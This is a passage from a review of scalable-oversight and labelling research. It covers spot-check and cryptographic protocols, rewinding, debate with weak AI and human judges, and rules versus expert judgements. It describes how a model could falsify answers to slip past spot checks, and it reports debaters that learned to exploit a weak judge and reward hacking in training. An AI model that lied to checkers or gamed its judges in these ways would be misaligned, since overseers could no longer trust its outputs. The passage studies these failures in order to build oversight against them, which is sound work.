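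The lawyer asks the model to commit to all 1,000 answers and then checks some of them at random. If more than 5% of the answers are false, each check has a less than 95% chance of landing on a correct one, so the probability that n checks find no false answers is below 0.95ⁿ. This limit is 4.8% for 59 checks and 0.99% for 90. A contract with 100,000 clauses would need the same number of checks for the same level of confidence.

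The model has to commit to its answers before it can tell which clauses the lawyer will check. Otherwise, it could answer honestly about those clauses and lie about the rest.

Many legal questions are not robust, however. If the company wanted to know whether every clause was acceptable, one false answer could change the result, and the lawyer would have to check 950 of the 1,000 clauses to have a 95% chance of finding it. Chen and colleagues motivate their work with a contract in which every passage must be correct, but their robustness condition excludes that case. They suggest that redundancy, such as taking the majority answer from several people, could make many tasks robust. It would not help here, because with three answers per clause, the model could change the result by falsifying two of the 3,000 answers, a smaller share than one of 1,000.

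Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that no protocol can efficiently check certain procedures that consult a human or another source whose inner workings the checker can't see. If the result depends on every answer from that source being right, the checker has to verify them all.

### When later questions depend on earlier answers

In the contract example, the lawyer knows all 1,000 questions in advance. In a real review, one answer often determines the next question. For example, the question about clause 40 may depend on whether the definition of "services" in clause 3 covers purchased apps. If it does, the question may be whether the company can delete them. A model that gives a false answer about clause 3 can then answer the wrong question about clause 40 correctly, and a lawyer who checks only clause 40 will find nothing wrong.

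The full protocol therefore has to establish that most answers are true and that each question follows from the earlier answers. Chen and colleagues offer two ways to do this.

The first sorts the questions into levels, so that each question depends only on answers from lower levels. The model begins by sending a checksum for each level, a short code calculated from that level's questions and answers. The checksums prevent the model from adjusting its earlier answers to fit later ones. The checker then works backward from the final result. At each level, the model proves that the questions it has just revealed follow from the levels below and that those levels match their checksums, and the checker verifies a few answers. The method works even against a model with unlimited computing power, but the number of human answers needed grows roughly with the number of levels divided by ε.

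The second uses cryptography, and the number of human answers doesn't depend on the levels:

1. The model writes down every question and answer and sends a hash of the whole list. This is a short code that, in practice, fits no other list the model could find.
2. It gives a short cryptographic proof that it knows a list with this hash, that each question follows from the earlier answers, and that the list leads to the claimed result.
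3. The checker picks 2/ε positions at random. The model reveals the questions and answers there and proves that they come from the original list.
4. The checker compares those answers with human judgement.

For ε = 0.05, that means 40 human judgements. If more than a fraction ε of the answers are false, the probability that the checks miss all of them is at most 1/e², or 13.5%. Repeating the protocol lowers this risk. The guarantee fails if the model has enough computing power to break the hash.

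Both methods require an exact description of the procedure, although the checker doesn't have to carry it out. They don't help with a task nobody knows how to break down into steps. Chen and colleagues have not tested the protocols, and they list finding realistic tasks that are robust enough as future work.

### Rewinding the model

Developers can save an AI model's state and restore it later, which cryptographers usually can't do with an untrusted party. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, October 2026) uses this ability. After the model has worked out its answers, the checker asks for one of them, restores the saved state, and asks for another. Because the model has no memory of the first request, it can't adapt the second answer to it, so the protocol needs no hash. It again requires on the order of 1/ε human answers.

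Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on images of handwritten digits, with a weak classifier in place of human judgement. The classifier used only six pixels at a time and was right 59.4% of the time. The checker had to verify whether most of these six-pixel views of an image supported a given digit. As the number of views rose from 256 to about 67 million, the median number that the checker had to verify stayed between 74 and 80. The chance of accepting a false result was below one in a trillion.

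These numbers are so low because the results were very robust, with ε at about 0.31. With ε at 0.05, the same level of certainty would take about 555 checks. The researchers also selected images on which the majority was correct and fairly clear. At the largest sizes, the model that produced the proof needed about 60 times as much computing time as the original calculation. The guarantee fails if the model can store information somewhere that the checker does not rewind.

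### Weak judges that gave better rewards

Debate has worked less consistently in experiments than in theory. In earlier work, debate often helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, but it helped much less when the judge could see everything. Elasky and colleagues tested the harder case, in which the judge sees the whole task and the proposed answer. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with known correct answers.

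One model proposed a solution and argued for it. In the debate condition, a copy of the same model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The baseline, called consultancy, had no critic. The table gives the change in the judge's macro-F1, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. The last two columns come from a review of transcripts and give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had worked through the solution itself.

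| Debater | Judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

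Debate helped three of the five judges. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points but remained statistically significant. The three judges endorsed 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions, while rejecting about as many correct ones as before. This is useful for training because, in the experiments on noisy verifiers, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward correct ones. Replacing the critic with a second proposer did not produce the same gain on code, so the benefit there did not come just from using more computation.

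The critics in the three successful pairs were clearly better than their judges at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the other two pairs, critic and judge were about equally good, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Because these two problems occurred together, the experiment can't show whether either alone would make debate fail, and five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

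Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. In the successful pairs, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as those who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit from a single critique. Elasky and colleagues did not train any models on these verdicts, though, so longer debates might still help in training.

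### Human judges and AI judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied whether debate can correct mistaken beliefs. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate. Across five experiments, 507 people each judged one debate. About half of them started with a false belief about the general topic.

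Debate raised the accuracy of individual human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the baseline, where a single model argued for one of the statements and the judge could ask questions, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% with debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, narrowly missing statistical significance. Debate gave AI judges no comparable gain in most other settings.

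The improvement in people's accuracy is less impressive than its size suggests. They started below the 50% that guessing would give, which left more room to improve, and finished only a little above it. Both of those AI judges were far more accurate than the people, even after the debate. Carro and colleagues also asked some people about a related statement that the debate had not covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but not significantly, so this is weak evidence that the corrections carry over to other questions.

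The two sets of experiments don't necessarily conflict. A judge can test a critic's claim about a program by working through an example, but can't verify a claim about the history of supersonic aircraft by reasoning alone. Carro and colleagues also assigned each debater a statement to defend, so one debater always argued for something false. Elasky and colleagues' critics could agree with a correct solution.

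Using several judges helped people more than it helped AI models. When Carro and colleagues combined human verdicts by weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. No way of combining AI judges significantly improved their accuracy. When panels of similar judges discussed their verdicts, minorities that were right abandoned their answer more often than minorities that were wrong adopted the right one. The opposite happened in diverse panels.

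Other researchers have begun to train models through debate. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which reinforcement learning with a weaker AI judge made models more accurate at mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In another 2026 study, debate led to less reward hacking than standard training on an AI model's feedback.

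## Rules and expert judgements compared and combined

An expert with a week to spare can write rules or judge a model's outputs, and these tasks differ in more than the time they take.

| | Symbolic rules | Expert judgements |
|---|---|---|
| What the expert supplies | One general statement | A verdict on each sampled output |
| Cost of covering more data | Almost nothing | More verdicts, if the sample has to grow |
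| The criterion | The expert must put it into words | The expert only has to recognize it |
| Typical error | The same mistake on every similar case | Scattered mistakes, plus any bias the experts share |
| How to find an error | Read some of the cases that the rule covers | Ask a second expert about the same outputs |

The difference in cost between rules and expert judgements is smaller than it looks, because reward models and spot checks let a few expert judgements cover a large amount of data. However, a reward model needs new judgements as training changes the replies it scores.

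### Why some mistakes average out

If lawyers misjudge 10% of sentences at random, asking three lawyers about each sentence and taking the majority cuts the error rate to 2.8%. Training a model has a similar effect without the extra work. If the training data contain 20 nearly identical sentences, each with a 10% chance of a wrong label, the chance that half or more of those labels are wrong is about 7 in a million, so the model will almost certainly learn the right answer for that kind of sentence.

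Suppose a rule labels as unfair every clause containing "terminate" and "sole discretion", and 10% of those clauses are fair because either side may end the contract. The rule's error rate is 10%, but it mislabels every one of these mutual clauses. A model trained on these labels learns that mutual clauses are unfair, and more data labelled by the same rule increases its confidence in that error.

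Experts' mistakes average out only if they are independent. A shared preference, like the one for US hotline numbers, survives any number of votes.

A repeated mistake is at least easier to find and fix. If a rule is wrong on 10% of the cases it covers, someone who reads 30 of them has a 96% chance of seeing at least one mistake. One edit to the rule can then correct every similar case, whereas fixing a random mistake corrects only one label.

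### Forty hours of expert time

Suppose a lawyer has 40 hours, enough to write one set of rules or to make 480 judgements at five minutes each. The model only classifies sentences as fair or unfair, so judging its answer right or wrong gives as much information as a label (if "fair" is wrong, the sentence is unfair). The better use of the lawyer's time then depends on the crossover point, which is the number of labels ordinary training needs to match the rules. Making judgements is better if that number is 200, and writing rules is better if it is 1,000. Some of the crossover points measured so far are below 480 and others are above it.

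*How Many Labels Does a Language Need?* (2026) gives an idea of what 480 labels can do. It recommends 400 to 800 labels per language for sorting news in African languages by topic, enough for a simple model to reach 90% to 95% of its best performance. Recognizing sentiment on social media takes thousands. Rules would therefore help more with sentiment than with topics. A large pretrained model needs far fewer labels. It reached about 93% of its full performance on news topics with ten examples per topic.

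If writing a rule set takes only eight hours of the budget, the lawyer still has time for 384 judgements, so the rules only have to be more useful than the 96 judgements they replaced.

Five minutes per judgement is also only a guess. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took an average of 419 seconds to choose the better of two long replies, so 40 hours would yield 343 judgements. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), annotators took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes per pair, so 40 hours would yield between 480 and 14,400. It may also be worth asking annotators for reasons. In the first study, marking the passages they liked or disliked took only 9% longer than choosing alone and produced an average of 10.4 training pairs instead of one. Most of those pairs were synthetic, though, so they probably carry less than ten times the information of a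 single pair.

The calculation changes if the definition of unfairness changes. If the European Court of Justice declared unilateral change clauses fair, the lawyer could delete one condition from the rules. The judgements would be nearly as easy to update, because only about 41 of 480 random sentences are unfair and rereading those takes three and a half hours. Updating the judgements for a wider definition would take longer, because any of the 439 sentences judged fair might now be unfair and rereading them takes almost 37 hours.

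Suppose editing the rules for a second version of the task takes four hours, bringing the total for both versions to 44 hours. Experts could make 528 judgements in that time, or 264 per version if none can be reused. Rules are then the better use of the time if the crossover point is above 264, rather than above 480 as with a single version. A third version that also takes four hours of editing lowers the threshold to 192.

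There is a little evidence that rules carry over to new data. In the user study of the labeling tool DALL, Li and colleagues had nine people label 10,000 tweets and let them reuse rules they had written for restaurant reviews. Their labels quickly became accurate, although both tasks were about sentiment.

These calculations count only the expert's hours. *Reverse Supervision at Scale* (Makrehchi, 2025) also includes the costs of preparing data, computing, delay and risk, any of which could change the answer.

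### The few direct comparisons

Very few studies compare rules and experts on the same task. In one that does, OpenAI's experiment with rule-based rewards, the rules led to fewer needless refusals but more unsafe replies than human rankings did.

Li and colleagues' study compares rules with labels rather than judgements. Groups of nine people labeled 370 restaurant reviews by hand, with Snorkel's rules or with DALL. Accuracy rose steadily with hand labeling, since unread reviews counted as errors. Accuracy with Snorkel jumped early, then rose more slowly and ended clearly below that of DALL, which roughly matched hand labeling. Rules alone are a poor choice when people can read everything. The participants had computer science backgrounds, so experts in other fields might find writing rules harder.

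*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 30 realistic legal tasks at three levels of quality, set through the prompt. Practicing lawyers scored the answers using rubrics that legal experts had written for each task and, separately, picked the better of two answers. The ranking from these choices had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, compared with 0.150 for the rubric scores, and choosing took less than half as long as scoring. The pattern was the same when language models did the grading.

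A single verdict was much less reliable than the final ranking. It favored the intended answer 66.9% of the time, compared with 54.2% for rubric scores. But each task had 51 verdicts, or 17 for each pair of quality levels if they were evenly spread. If 17 independent verdicts are each 66.9% accurate, the majority is right about 93% of the time. The lawyers also produced about 51 rubric scores per task, so random errors had a similar chance to average out. The low correlation therefore suggests that the rubrics measured something other than the intended quality.

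This might be because good legal work is hard to put into words, but the rubrics or the intended order could also be flawed. Yang and colleagues limit their conclusion to these rubrics and this way of producing good and bad answers. They did not train a model on either kind of feedback, and they cite earlier work in which models trained with rubrics followed instructions better than models trained with preferences.

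### Many weak labels or a few good ones

Rule-made labels are cheap and often wrong, so a related question is how to divide a budget between cheap labels and good ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024) ran an early test in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. They priced a correct label at $1 and a weak label at $0.10. They used a small model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, to produce the weak labels, then trained Llama-3 8B on those first and the correct ones second. The table gives Llama's accuracy with the best division of each budget, averaged over three sets of yes-or-no tasks.

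| Budget | Accuracy | Weak labels, as a share of all labels |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

Buying only weak labels worked best on a very small budget, a mixture of weak and correct labels on a medium one, and only correct labels on a large one. At $257, the best mixture was roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 correct ones, with about half the money spent on each type. Putting two labeled examples in the prompt raised accuracy by up to 5 points at the same cost.

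Larger models needed fewer correct labels. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, 256 correct labels were enough to bring out most of Llama-3 70B's knowledge, but not always enough for the 8B model. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with about ten. Models have improved much since then, so weak labels are probably less useful today on tasks where a model already has the relevant knowledge. Mallen and Belrose also trained their weak labeler on 8,000 correct labels, which the budgets don't count. With a rule set, the expert does the work once, and each further label takes nearly no effort.

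In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) used 500 judged pairs to train a linear classifier on a language model's activations to tell preferred replies from rejected ones. The classifier then produced weak labels for up to 50,000 more pairs, and they trained the language model on those. This consistently worked better than training on the 500 pairs directly. In most settings, it was competitive with training on 50 to 100 times as many human judgements.

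The classifier was 57% to 62% accurate on the HH-RLHF dataset, where people agree with each other on only about 63% of pairs. On the Nectar dataset, where preferences were more predictable, Qwen 3 14B judged the replies correctly 90% of the time without any of this training, while a classifier trained on a smaller model's activations was right 75% of the time.

Human judgements may matter more for groups with unusual preferences. In PRISM, a collection of preferences from people of many backgrounds, pretrained models had different activations for preferred and rejected replies, but standard alignment training reduced or erased the difference. Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that aligned models are poor judges for such groups. But they used a language model to evaluate the trained models in their main experiments, so people from those groups still need to check the results.

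An expert can also choose between two cheap labels instead of supplying the correct one. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) treats these choices as a middle tier, less informative and less expensive than correct labels. It derives a method for deciding which kind to buy for each example under a fixed budget.

### Asking experts where the rules fail

Combining the two approaches usually makes more sense than choosing one. A program can apply the rules to everything and send the expert only the cases they handle badly. DALL selects three groups of cases:

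- every case on which all the rules abstain
- the 10% of cases on which the rules' votes are most evenly split
- the 10% on which a model trained on the merged labels has the smallest gap between its two most likely answers

Entropy measures how evenly the rules' votes are split. If ten rules vote on a sentence, a five-to-five split scores 1 bit and a nine-to-one split scores 0.47. In a test with 18 people who labeled news articles, accuracy leveled off when they had only the rules, because they kept seeing articles that the rules already covered. Selecting articles in these ways raised accuracy. If the rules allow several interpretations of the concepts, the expert can instead answer the questions that eliminate the most interpretations.

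*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) applies a similar idea to labels from language models. Its method keeps a model's high-confidence labels and uses expert labels for the rest, while holding the overall error below a chosen limit. On a set of articles, this saved about 14% of the expert labels with GPT-4o and 8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Training a program to choose between the two models for each article saved about 42%.

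These methods miss mistakes that the rules share, because the expert never sees cases on which the rules agree. Some of the budget should therefore go to a random sample of those cases. As in the contract spot checks, 59 judgements would probably turn up at least one error if the error rate were 5%.

Expert judgements can also produce rules. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 experts compared pairs of research reports, at least three to a pair, and their majority verdicts supplied the training data for learning rubrics. The experts did not have to explain what made a report good. A person can read and correct the learned rubrics more easily than a reward model.

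### Filters that learn from a few labels

Expert labels can also train a filter for weak labels. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) does this for weak-to-strong training. Its filter is a small network that uses the weak model's activations at the end of an answer to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. The filter trains on questions with known answers, which can come from a different dataset. The strong model then trains only on the weak model's answers with the highest estimates.

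The table gives the strong model's accuracy in percent after training on the same number of labels from each source.

| Task | Strong model | Before training | Random weak labels | Filtered weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | OLMo2-13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Competition math | Qwen3-8B | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3-14B | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
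| Chess puzzles | OLMo2-13B | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

On general knowledge, filtered labels produced 96% of the improvement that correct labels did, and random weak labels produced 12%. These percentages measure improvement from the strong model's accuracy before training. OpenAI's measure starts from the weak model's accuracy, 43.1%, and would put the random labels at 83%.

Qwen3-14B did better at chess when trained on a weak model's filtered answers than on the dataset's own answers, mainly because of which puzzles the filter kept. On the same puzzles, training with the dataset's answers gave 43.6%, close to the 44.1% with the weak model's. The filter tended to keep easier puzzles, but choosing similarly easy puzzles without the filter didn't help the larger models. Some moves that the dataset counted as wrong were also at least as good as its own, according to the chess program Stockfish.

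A good filter can need many labels. For chess, the filter's AUC rose from 0.76 with 100 labeled examples to 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 50,000. Filters worked on new datasets in the same format but did worse when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. A lawyer therefore couldn't assume that a filter trained on general questions would work on contracts.

A few expert judgements can at least show how strict the filter should be. If an expert checks n of the labels above a given threshold and finds a share r wrong, then with probability 1 − δ the true share is at most

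r + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

With 6 mistakes in 300 labels and δ = 0.05, this limit is 0.02 + 0.07, or about 9%. The formula holds for one threshold chosen in advance. Trying many thresholds on the same labels weakens the guarantee. In Uzunoğlu and colleagues' chess experiments, the filter kept 16% of the weak labels when the limit was 10%.

Kato, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels*, had a model filter its own solutions to math problems:

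1. Qwen2.5-0.5B solved 200 problems with known answers, and a program marked each solution right or wrong.
2. A copy of the model trained on those marks to become a verifier.
3. The model solved 100,000 more problems without known answers.
4. The verifier accepted 34,731 of these solutions, and a program kept the 2,911 it was most certain about.
5. The model trained on those solutions and the original 200 problems.

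The method reached 30.1% accuracy, compared with 26.6% after training on the 200 problems alone and 30.6% after training on 3,000 labeled problems. Both the verifier and the strict selection mattered. Training on all 100,000 solutions gave 25.6%, about the same as no training, and training on everything the verifier accepted gave 27.4%. On questions about images, the method reached 54.1% with 200 labels, close to the 54.5% reached with 2,000.

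The method used more labels than these numbers include. The math experiment used another 500 labeled problems to decide when to stop training, and the image experiment used another 891 questions. At five minutes each, 700 labels would take 58 hours, which is more time than the lawyer has. The math test had only 500 problems, so each accuracy has a margin of error of about 4 points. Kato and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept on small models.

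### Experts who can only rule answers out

Some questions involve more fields than any one expert knows. A cardiologist who cannot diagnose a patient may still be sure that the problem is not heart disease. This judgement is formally a constraint, because it rules out one answer and leaves the others open. If there are four equally likely answers, ruling one out provides 0.42 of the 2 bits of information in a full label.

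Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show how to measure a model's accuracy from such verdicts. Suppose each question has K possible answers and the model is right with probability A. An expert has excluded one wrong answer per question, and each of the K − 1 wrong answers was equally likely to be the excluded one. When the model is right, it never picks the excluded answer. When it is wrong, it picks it with probability 1/(K − 1). The rate at which the model picks the excluded answer is therefore

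r = (1 − A)/(K − 1)

and solving for A gives

A = 1 − (K − 1) × r

If there are four options and the model picks the excluded answer 10% of the time, its accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.7.

The estimate depends on how the excluded answers are chosen. Suppose the model is right 70% of the time and otherwise always makes the same tempting mistake. If experts exclude only the two implausible answers, the model never picks an excluded one, and the formula gives an accuracy of 100%. To prevent this, Yin and colleagues assign one expert to each answer. For each question, a program picks an expert at random, and that expert judges whether their assigned answer is right. A "no" excludes the answer, and a "yes" gives an ordinary label.

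Exclusions give less precise estimates of accuracy than ordinary labels do. With K options and an accuracy of A, it takes 1 + (K − 2)/A exclusions to match the precision of one ordinary label. That is 3.9 exclusions with four options and an accuracy of 0.7, and 71 with 16 options and an accuracy of 0.2. In the four-option example, the margin of error on the 70% accuracy would be about 10 points from 300 exclusions, compared with 5 points from 300 ordinary labels.

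Combining estimates from ordinary labels and exclusions therefore helps, with more weight given to the more precise estimate. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, GPT-5-nano scored 78.0% on the full answer key. Three estimates, each from 300 exclusions, averaged 77.0%, with a standard deviation of 12.5 points. Combining 300 ordinary labels with K − 1 times as many exclusions averaged 78.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. The combination was less accurate on GPQA, a small set of difficult science questions, where it gave 65.1% and the full key gave 59.5%.

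Yin and colleagues also used exclusions to choose among automatically designed systems of language-model agents. The chosen systems beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks. In these tests, a program generated the exclusions from the answer keys, so no real specialists took part. Specialists might make mistakes or disagree about where their fields end.

A symbolic rule can also exclude answers, but it excludes the same ones every time it applies. For example, a rule that limits "sole discretion" clauses to termination, change or content removal always excludes every other type. These exclusions can still guide training, but using them in this formula would give a misleading accuracy.
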